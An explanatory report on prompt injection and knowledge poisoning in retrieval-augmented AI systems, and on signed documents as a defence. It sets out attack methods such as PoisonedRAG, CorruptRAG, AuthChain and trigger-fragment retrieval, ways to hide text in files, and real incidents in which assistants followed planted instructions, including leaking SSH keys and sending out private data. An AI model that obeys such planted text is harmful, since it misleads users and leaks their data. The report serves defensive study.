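# Prompt injection and poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented AI systems, and signed data as a defence

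## What does a retrieval-augmented system read, and who can write to it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a language model answers a question using passages that a search program retrieves when the question arrives. Without retrieval, the model relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date and will not cover an organisation's private files. A RAG system searches a stored collection of documents, called the knowledge base, and gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. Its operators can update the answers by updating the documents, without changing the model. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the technique in a 2020 paper, but machines were answering questions from stored data much earlier. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, mention one that could answer questions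 about American baseball statistics by 1961.

This arrangement is a security risk because anyone who can change the documents can change the system's answers and, where the system can also send messages or fill in forms, its actions. They can do this without access to the model and without typing anything into the chat window. Some defenders try to filter out bad passages. Others propose that organizations that issue authoritative documents sign them, so that software can check where a passage came from.

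Most people meet RAG through web search. Google tells website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode, its features that write an answer to a search, use RAG over its index of web pages. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. In the UK, three-quarters of online adults read AI-written search summaries at least sometimes, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom quoted in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In the United States, 60% of all adults say they read them, according to the Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026).

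### One question, from document to answer

Suppose an advice charity runs an assistant that answers questions on tax and benefits. The charity is the operator, the body that runs the RAG system. The government departments whose guidance it loads are publishers, the bodies that issue the documents. A carer asks how much they can earn in a week before losing their benefit. The relevant department's current page gives the limit as £200 (an invented figure).

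The charity is also invented, but it has a close real counterpart in GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service launched in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. In the weeks after a quiet release that March, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. There too, the operator and publisher are separate bodies. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes a single answer that combines material from the tax authority HMRC, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education. The same agency's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the system works inside, and the steps below draw on its details.

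A retrieval-augmented system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. In this stage, called ingestion, it loads, splits, embeds and indexes each document so that it can retrieve it later. A loader fetches the department's page and reduces it to text. GOV.UK Chat loads only guidance published on GOV.UK, and its engineers use metadata (data about each page, such as its type) to favour authoritative, up-to-date pages and leave out any that contain personal information.

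Next, a splitter cuts the text into chunks, the passage-sized pieces that the system retrieves and shows to the model. A badly placed cut can separate a figure from the sentence that explains whom it applies to. GOV.UK Chat therefore splits each page by section and keeps the headings above each chunk.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's topic. Texts on similar topics get similar lists. The GOV.UK team tested several such models and chose Amazon's Titan. Finally, the system stores each embedding in an index with the chunk's text and a note of its source.

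When the carer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers as well, and the system compares that list with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a chunk *c*, each a list of *n* numbers:

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q*₁*c*₁ + *q*₂*c*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*c*ₙ) / (√(*q*₁² + … + *q*ₙ²) × √(*c*₁² + … + *c*ₙ²))

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the overall size of each list, so only the direction counts. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the carer's question is (2, 1, 0) and the chunk on the earnings limit is (4, 2, 1), the similarity is 10 / (√5 × √21), or about 0.98. A chunk on renewing a driving licence, at (0, 1, 3), scores 1 / (√5 × √10),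 or about 0.14.

The system retrieves the *k* highest-scoring chunks, where *k* is a small number that the operator picks, such as five. The formula does not measure whether a chunk is true. A copy of the department's page with £900 in place of £200 is on the same topic, so its embedding is almost the same and it scores about as well as the original. Some systems re-rank the results by other criteria. GOV.UK Chat also weights results by document type to favour more current and relevant material, and its engineers worked out the weights with content specialists.

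Software then combines the operator's standing instructions, the retrieved chunks and the carer's question into the prompt, the full text that the model receives. GOV.UK Chat passes in each chunk as a structured record with the page's description and the headings above the chunk, and its standing instructions are to base the answer only on GOV.UK guidance. The model writes the answer and cites the pages it used. GOV.UK Chat has one guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers and another that validates the response afterwards. Its main protection against a bad page is probably that it loads only official guidance.

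### The write paths

Few operators can be so strict. An advice charity's staff would want the assistant to know the local office hours, the answers they gave last month and other information that no department publishes. Each extra source adds a write path, a route for text to enter the knowledge base or the assistant's memory.

| Write path | What the charity's assistant takes from it | Who can write there |
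|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | Departments' guidance, other charities' advice | The site's owner, anyone who breaks into the site, and visitors if the page carries comments |
| Shared drives | Briefing notes, forms, leaflets | Staff with edit rights, and outsiders whose attachments staff save there |
| Wikis | Working answers to common questions | Anyone with an account, often with no review |
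| Support tickets | Past enquiries and the replies to them | Any member of the public |
| Vendor feeds | A supplier's table of current benefit rates | The supplier, and anyone with access to its systems |
| Saved notes | Facts the assistant keeps from earlier conversations | The assistant, drawing on whatever users typed and documents contained |

The charity sets the permissions on its own drives and wiki, but it must still guard against insiders, meaning attackers who hold valid credentials. It can't set permissions on a department's website or a supplier's database, and support tickets are designed to accept text from strangers.

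A page on an official domain can include text written by outsiders. The Government Digital Service's blog post announcing the launch of GOV.UK Chat has readers' comments below it, and a loader that saved the whole page would store those too. (GOV.UK Chat itself draws on guidance, not blog posts.) Search engines draw on a much wider range of sources. Google says its AI features can show what people say about products in blogs, videos and forum discussions, as well as product listings, which merchants can supply through feeds.

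An assistant's saved notes are the easiest path to overlook, because no outsider appears to have written them. If a user or a document causes the assistant to record something false, the note remains after the conversation ends and can come up in another user's conversation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three such attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, which plant records in an assistant's memory to influence its later retrieval, planning or actions.

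How an attacker uses a write path matters as much as which path it is. The simplest method is to add a document. The department's page stays in the knowledge base and the false page competes with it for the *k* places in the prompt, so the model may well receive two contradictory pages. PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack of this type, adds five passages for each question it targets. The added document can also be a forged update, such as a notice that the limit has gone up to £900, which makes the genuine page look like the old version.

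Editing a stored document requires more access, since the attacker needs permission to change that particular file or wiki page. But the edit also removes the true figure, leaving no contradiction that the model or a filter could detect.

An attacker can also change the source, by altering the department's page or the supplier's table before the next scheduled load. The charity's logs then record a routine fetch from a trusted address, and every check that compares the stored copy with the copy that arrived will pass, because the two are identical.

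### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

The text that an attacker plants can do two quite different jobs.

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. For example, an attacker sends the charity a support ticket containing an instruction for the assistant to give out the attacker's phone number as the official helpline.

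Knowledge poisoning means planting or altering documents so that the system gives false answers. For example, an attacker posts a convincing copy of the guidance with the earnings limit changed to £900, and a carer who relies on the assistant's answer earns too much and loses the benefit.

Prompt injection works by making the model depart from its task, but a poisoned document can produce a wrong answer from a model that does its task well. The Government Digital Service judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, including groundedness, which requires responses to follow the retrieved GOV.UK content strictly. This is a sensible guard against invented answers, but a perfectly grounded assistant that retrieves the £900 page will still tell the carer £900. The two attacks also leave different traces, although a single document can carry both. A filter can look for an order addressed to an AI system,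 because such an order is out of place in benefits guidance, whereas a wrong number looks like any other number.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Because malicious text may look harmless, a defender can instead check where the text came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptography has standard tools for both checks.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any byte changes. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. If someone changes £200 to £900 in the department's page, the new string will look nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different page with the same string. If the charity records a hash of each document on arrival, it can later detect edits to the stored copy. But anyone can compute a hash, and it doesn't show who made it, so this check won't detect an attacker who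 can replace both the page and its stored hash.

A key pair, two mathematically linked numbers, fills that gap. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Computing the private key from the public key is infeasible.

A digital signature is a value made with a private key that lets anyone with the matching public key check who signed which bytes. The department's software typically hashes the page and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which is sent with the page. The page stays readable. The charity's software checks the page and signature against the department's public key, and the check passes only if the page is unaltered and the signature came from the matching private key. An attacker who changes the page on the department's web server but does not hold the private key can no longer get the change past this check at the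 next load. The charity must already have the right public key, and the check does not show whether the £200 figure is correct.

### Where attacks and defences sit

Signing acts early in the pipeline, where researchers have built few defences. Xu and colleagues selected 135 studies made public between May 2020 and April 2026: 64 mainly on attacks, 56 mainly on defences and 15 on evaluation. They divide the pipeline into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and re-ranking, prompt assembly, generation, and response and remediation. They also identify four surfaces where attackers act (S1 to S4) and four matching layers where defenders can act (L1 to L4).

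| Point in the pipeline | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base, before retrieval (S1, L1) | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval (S2, L2) | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text in the prompt, and generation (S3, L3) | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private content (S4, L4) | 16 | 19 |

The last row covers attackers who want to read the knowledge base rather than write to it. In the other rows, attackers are mostly at the start of the pipeline and defenders are mostly towards the end.

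Xu and colleagues file each study under the first point at which its main attack or control acts, so an attack that plants instructions in the knowledge base counts under S1 even though it takes effect in the prompt. They also use "knowledge poisoning" broadly, for any malicious content inserted before retrieval, including instructions. The single entry at S3 therefore doesn't show that injection is rare. Many of the defences at L2 and L3 are designed to catch poisoned text after it has got in, so more than four defences address the 42 attacks. The table counts what researchers chose to publish, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do.

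Still, most of these defences let the text in and try to deal with it later. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the later checks rely on poisoned text looking abnormal or lacking support from other documents, while recent attacks produce fluent text that fits its surroundings. They also find that in 31 of the 64 attack studies, the attacker seeks an effect across questions or records not known in advance, such as every question about carers' benefits, however the user words it. Only two of the 56 defence studies aim at protection on that scale, and both protect private content from leaking.

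Of the four defences at L1, D-RAG decentralises access control and the records of where documents came from, and Proof-Carrying Answers ties cryptographic evidence of origin to the path from source to answer. The other two, RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible for it.

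## How can a retrieved document give the model orders?

The model receives the whole prompt, from the charity's standing instructions to the carer's question, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and writes its answer by predicting one token after another. A sentence from the charity's engineers and a sentence that a stranger typed into a support ticket arrive in the same form. Engineers can label the chunks as reference material, and developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions. Both measures help, but the labels are also just tokens. The model usually follows them because of its training, but nothing in the format forces it to.

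The model also cannot disregard every instruction in a document. Benefits guidance is full of instructions that the assistant should pass on, such as telling carers to report a change in their earnings. The model must infer from the text alone who is telling whom to do what, and the attacker chooses part of that text.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chat window. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could reach other people's assistants by leaving instructions where the system would retrieve them. They tried this on code-completion tools, their own applications and Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant. When a user had Bing Chat open beside a web page, instructions on the page could steer the model even if the user couldn't see them.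 The attacker didn't need to script every step, because the model might on its own run further searches for evidence supporting a planted claim, or show only some of its sources. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but didn't measure how often it would work.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language many programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor types in a "name" box into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the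 visitor typed as a value, even if it looks like a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Engineers who accept it will expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query. That fix works because a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

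The post instead suggests a comparison with the "confused deputy", an old name for a program that is tricked into using its special permissions for an outsider who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable", so engineers can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage, mainly by using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do.

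This argument concerns guarantees and doesn't imply that models usually follow planted instructions. The rate at which they do depends on their training, and developers can measure and reduce it.

### One attack, step by step

Take the support ticket that tells the charity's assistant to give out the attacker's phone number as the official helpline.

The attacker first has to get the text into the charity's knowledge base. This is easy, because the charity accepts tickets from anyone and loads past tickets there alongside the official guidance.

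Next, the system has to retrieve the chunk containing the malicious text. Many experiments skip this step by putting the text straight into the prompt. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections, on subjects such as news, finance and science. When they planted malicious text without adapting it to the search, the system never retrieved it in response to a natural question. A bare order to an AI system isn't about carers' benefits, so its embedding is far from that of the carer's question, and the genuine guidance ranks higher.

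Chang and colleagues get round this by dividing the planted text into two parts. The attack fragment, *d*, contains the instruction. The trigger fragment, *x*, goes in front of it and serves only to get the chunk retrieved. If *E* is the embedding model and *q* is the user's question, the attacker looks for an *x* that makes this score as high as possible:

*f*(*x*) = cos(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* followed by *d*))

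The chunk enters the prompt if fewer than *k* genuine chunks score higher. The attacker can't see the charity's other documents, so doesn't know what score is enough and uses a program that aims for the highest score it can find. The program generates many candidate triggers, gets their embeddings from the model's provider, keeps the ones that score best and generates more like them. A trigger can be as short as ten tokens. For OpenAI's embedding models, the search cost as little as $0.21 per targeted question. Across eight embedding models, the planted text was retrieved almost every time.

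The attacker needs to anticipate roughly what people will ask and have access to the embedding model the system uses. Neither is much of an obstacle with a benefits charity, because carers' questions are predictable and operators sometimes publish which model they use, as the GOV.UK Chat team did.

Once the chunk is in the prompt, the model may report the instruction, ignore it or follow it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested this with models that write compliance documents from industrial source material. Instructions inside the source document succeeded in 57.0% of trials on average, compared with 73.2% for instructions appended to the prompt. "Override" attacks had the lowest success rate, 37% when placed in the source document, and attacks that falsified the output had the highest. An instruction that fits the task may therefore be more dangerous than one that tries to replace it.

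Howard (2026) describes a small demonstration in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, received an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that was invisible on the page. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. The extra problem was harmless, but its author had changed the assistants' task without the user's knowledge.

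The effect depends on what the system can do. If it only writes answers, it gives a slanted one, and the carer rings the wrong number. If it can also read private files and run programs, it may leak data. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, a user asked a team of AI agents running on GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common topic. A single planted email made the agents send out the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in more than 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

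A tool call can also operate physical devices. In August 2025, researchers used Google Calendar invitations to open windows and turn on a boiler in a real apartment, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*.

Finally, the instruction may tell the assistant to save something to its memory. If the charity's assistant saves the false helpline number as a fact, it can keep giving out the number after staff have found and deleted the ticket. To undo the attack, the charity has to find the saved note as well. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this kind of attack in 2023.

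### Text that only software reads

Anyone who opened the attacker's ticket might notice an order addressed to an AI system, so attackers often hide it. This works because a loader usually discards a file's appearance when it converts the file to text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to hide text in a PDF: matching it to the background colour, shrinking it to about one point, placing it outside the page or behind something else, and putting it in a layer that the viewer doesn't display. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes malicious fonts, which display one set of letters while the file contains another. Web pages can carry hidden text in comments, which browsers don't show.

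In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested how often such tricks get past loaders. They built a toolkit of 19 techniques for Word files, web pages and PDFs. Some injected text that a reader would not see, and others obscured text so that it would not load properly. Across 357 scenarios with five popular loaders, the attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time. This figure does not directly measure how often a model would follow a planted instruction, but the researchers also got attacks to work on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants service.

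More recent work shows that extracted text can still differ widely from what a reader sees on the page. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It found 19 places in these formats where at least one program extracted text that a reader would not see, and 12 where a program dropped text that a reader would see.

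Some of Li's attacks hide nothing. One uses Excel's number formatting, which can display a stored 1,000,000 as $1,000 because accountants often show figures in thousands. A manager who opens the file sees $1,000, while the model receives 1,000,000. This trick misled all four chat assistants tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and three of four coding agents in at least nine trials out of ten. The file contains no instruction, so the attack belongs with planted falsehoods.

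Li considers the danger greatest when the person who inspects a file is not the person who acts on the model's answer. RAG systems normally work this way. For example, a charity worker might glance at a leaflet and save it to the shared drive, and months later a carer might receive an answer based on hidden text that the worker never saw. A publisher's signature would not help if the hidden text was in the file when it was signed, since a signature covers every byte, visible or not.

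An operator could avoid the problem by giving the model pictures of the pages, but Li estimates that this costs about a hundred times as much as extracting text. Li's remedy, Prism, uses the file's formatting rules to work out what a reader would see and passes only that text to the model. It takes about half a millisecond per document, with a slower check for cases the rules don't settle.

### Documented cases

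Attempts at prompt injection are now easy to find, but evidence that they worked is much scarcer.

The case closest to the charity's is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails. *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Infostart, explains how researchers demonstrated it. An attacker sent one email containing a hidden instruction. The email stayed in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot a question it seemed relevant to. Copilot could then retrieve the email and follow the instruction to leak information. The user did not have to click a link, open an attachment or even read the email.

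Companies have also tried to write to assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make an assistant remember the company favourably. Many of the companies put these prompts behind buttons on their websites that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contained both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners could install ready-made tools to add such buttons.

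All 31 were real businesses seeking publicity, in fields including health and finance. The instruction came from a link the user clicked, so retrieval was involved only when the assistant later drew on its memory. Microsoft notes that the prompts' effects varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot.

Courts have dealt with at least two cases of hidden text. In Connecticut, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion dated July 24, 2026 that contained tiny white type. The text directed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the plaintiff, according to the court's description quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. 404 Media reported that the court looked more closely because the document seemed to have extra white space. The court revoked the plaintiff's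 right to file electronically, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The attempt could not have worked on the court because it does not use AI, according to the OECD's entry on the incident (2026).

A Brazilian court that uses AI tools fined two lawyers who had hidden white text in a petition. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) says the text instructed those tools to review the petition without challenging it.

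In the largest count, Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. In more than 90% of these, applicants had hidden keywords (such as lists of skills) or invented experience, not instructions. On these figures, fewer than about 200 of the résumés contained a planted instruction in this report's sense.

According to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, the researchers deliberately did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decision, and some applicants may have used templates without knowing what they contained. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding self-promotional text with no new qualifications. The text reliably raised an applicant's ranking when the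 candidates were similar and few of them added it. When candidates differed more in quality, it helped less on average but sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

Academics have tried something similar on AI reviewers. Search Engine Journal recounts that in July 2025 Nikkei Asia found hidden text in draft papers from researchers at 14 institutions, including instructions to give only positive reviews. Criminals have used the method too. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found fraudulent emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

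In one of the few cases with a visible effect, Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in the United States, hid a white-text instruction in an exam question telling AI systems to mention Madagascar, which had nothing to do with the subject. Infostart reports that 32 of 35 students mentioned Madagascar in their answers. This was not a controlled experiment, and nobody knows which models the students used, but it suggests that people often pass on a model's output without checking it.

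### How well current models resist

A model's resistance to injected instructions depends a good deal on how they arrive. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models against attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, through material such as emails, web pages and files, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol's indirect rate was about 75 times its direct rate. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments, and real systems may have more safeguards or face weaker attacks.

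How often an injection succeeds also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

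An outside firm, Gray Swan, tested the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Rival models of the same period, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had higher rates, up to 92%. The tests used different attacks and settings, so their results can't be used to rank different companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may resist attacks better.

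### When the attacker can try again

A success rate of 3.77% sounds low, but most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0377, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 32% after ten attempts, 85% after 50 and 98% after 100. Someone sending support tickets to the charity could make 100 attempts in an afternoon.

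Real attempts are not independent, however, and the published figures show how much this matters.

| Model and test | Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The measured rates are lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in one situation out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average success rate is 5% per attempt, but no number of retries will take the overall rate above 10%. So the simple formula is likely to overstate the risk. The measured risk is still high. Even with Opus 4.6's extra safeguards switched on, attacks had succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt.

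David C recommends that operators log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts before an attack works, and the early failures may show up in the logs.

But an attacker who has planted a document can wait, because each question that retrieves it is another attempt. If 1,000 carers ask a question that brings up the false helpline and the model follows the instruction 3.77% of the time, an average of about 38 will get the wrong phone number. The actual count could be close to zero or much higher, because every carer's prompt contains the same planted text. All 1,000 questions in the charity's logs would be ordinary ones from genuine users.

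## How can a few false documents change the answer?

An attacker's main difficulty is that the knowledge base usually holds the true document as well as the false one. The charity's assistant may retrieve both the department's page, which gives the carers' earnings limit as £200, and a false page that gives it as £900. The model's answer depends on which page it follows. Since 2024, researchers have been working out how few false documents an attacker needs. The first attacks used five for each question, and recent ones use one.

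### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG*. Their attacker picks a target question and a false answer. The attacker can add a few short texts to the knowledge base, but can't read what is already there or query the model. The system has to retrieve each planted text when someone asks the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the false answer after reading it (the generation condition).

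The researchers express the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Suppose there are *M* target questions. *Q*ᵢ is one of them, *R*ᵢ is the false answer chosen for it, *D* is the genuine knowledge base and Γ is the set of planted texts. The attacker looks for the Γ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/*M*) × Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(*Q*ᵢ, Top-*k*(*Q*ᵢ, *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R*ᵢ ]

Top-*k* is the set of *k* chunks that the system retrieves from the genuine and planted texts combined, and LLM is the answer the model gives after reading them. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if that answer is the false one and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

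The attacker can't calculate this, because it depends on documents and a model they can't see. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts, one for each condition.

The part called *I* contains the false information. To write it, the attacker asks a language model for about 30 words supporting the false answer, then tests them by giving the model only those words and the target question. If the model doesn't produce the false answer, the attacker asks for another version. GPT-4 needed between one and three tries on average.

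The other part, *S*, goes in front of *I* and gets the text retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever (the "black-box" setting) uses the target question itself as *S*, because an exact copy is the closest match to the question. If the operator uses a publicly available embedding model, the attacker can run the same model and adjust *S* word by word until the whole text matches the question as closely as possible (the "white-box" setting). Chang and colleagues' trigger fragments work on the same principle.

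Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three standard sets: Natural Questions, with 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia; HotpotQA, with 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia; and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million from the web. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five chunks each time. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-4, the rates ran from 88% to 99%. Whether the attacker knew the retriever made little difference to the success rate.

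Leaving out either part usually weakened the attack. When the researchers planted only copies of a target question from Natural Questions, the system always retrieved them but gave the false answer 3% of the time. When they planted only the false passages, the system retrieved about half of them and gave the false answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, though, the false passages alone were enough.

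The headline figures slightly overstate the attack's success. Even with no attack, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly, so in some cases there was no right answer to displace. The scoring program also counted any reply that contained the false answer as a success. This included a reply in which GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that in ours it was Andrew Lloyd Webber. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

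### Why five texts are enough among millions

The five texts planted for a question made up about one in every 536,000 texts in the Natural Questions collection. But the model reads only the *k* chunks retrieved for the question, so the attacker just has to get planted texts among them.

For *m* planted texts to take *m* of the *k* places, each must score higher than the genuine chunk ranked *k* − *m* + 1. If *k* = 5, a single planted text must outscore the fifth-best genuine chunk, while five planted texts must each outscore the best one. A bigger collection makes the attack harder only if it contains closer matches to the question. Millions of chunks on other subjects make no difference, because they would not reach the top five.

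In the Natural Questions test, planted chunks made up 0.0002% of the knowledge base but 96% of what the model read, an average of 4.8 chunks out of five. When the researchers repeated the test on a copy of English Wikipedia split into 21 million chunks, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

An operator can dilute the planted texts by raising *k*, the number of texts retrieved for each question. With *k* = 50, five planted texts make up at most a tenth of the retrieved texts. This made the attack less successful, but it still worked on 41% of the HotpotQA questions, and the operator had to pay for the model to process ten times as much text.

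Zou and colleagues also controlled how many of the five retrieved chunks were planted. These are the black-box success rates:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

So a single false text among four genuine chunks produced the false answer about half the time. This is less surprising given that the four genuine chunks seldom all contain the right answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what an ordinary system retrieved for 50 of the Natural Questions and found that, for most questions, fewer than three of the five chunks were relevant. One false text therefore typically competes with one or two relevant genuine ones.

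The attack is also narrow, which makes it hard to notice. Zou and colleagues put 1,000 other questions to the poisoned system. It retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. If the charity's staff tested their assistant on a sample of everyday questions, they would probably find nothing wrong unless they asked about the earnings limit.

### Attacks that need one document

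An attacker may be able to insert only one text, such as a single edit to a wiki page. PoisonedRAG is much less effective under this limit. When Zhang and colleagues restricted it to one poisoned text per question, it succeeded between 48% and 83% of the time, depending on the question set and on which of four GPT models produced the answers.

Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time with the same models and question sets. As in PoisonedRAG, the false document starts with a copy of the question. The attacker then dismisses the correct answer as something that many outdated documents still contain, and presents the false answer as confirmed by the latest data. The attacker must know the correct answer, but anyone who can use the assistant can ask it.

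One version of CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template as a more natural passage. The two worked about equally well. The template still worked when the researchers removed words such as "outdated" or "latest" one at a time, so the attack doesn't depend on a single keyword.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, which uses evidence and authority instead. A language model first identifies the kind of answer the question needs, the people, places or things it mentions, and how they are connected. It then writes a passage that covers all of these and leads to the false answer, so that the passage looks more complete than genuine chunks that each cover part of the question. A second program checks the passage for missing links and sends it back for revision. Finally, the attacker adds a recently dated endorsement attributed to a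 suitable institution.

Across six models, AuthChain's average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. The rate for PoisonedRAG with one text was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. AuthChain does not copy the question into the document, so a simple filter that looks for copied questions would miss it. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes another attack that avoids copying the question.

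A separate experiment measured the effect of the claimed authority. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and altered genuine documents to give wrong answers. When three-quarters of the documents given to GPT-4o were correct, it gave the wrong answer 2.5% of the time. After the researchers added invented endorsements from institutions to the altered documents, the rate rose to 46.1%. GPT-4o could not check whether the institutions had endorsed anything.

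The evidence-chain style also helps true documents. When three-quarters of the documents were false, rewriting the true ones in this style raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.2%. Publishers could therefore make their pages harder to displace by answering a question completely on one page instead of splitting the answer across two.

In the newest of the three attacks, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker invents a history of how the fact changed. The planted document first states the accepted answer, then describes made-up events that overturned it, and ends with a list of authorities that supposedly now agree on the false answer. In the paper's example, the question is who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The document says that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise, then describes newly catalogued studio contracts that supposedly show it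 was Hugh Grant.

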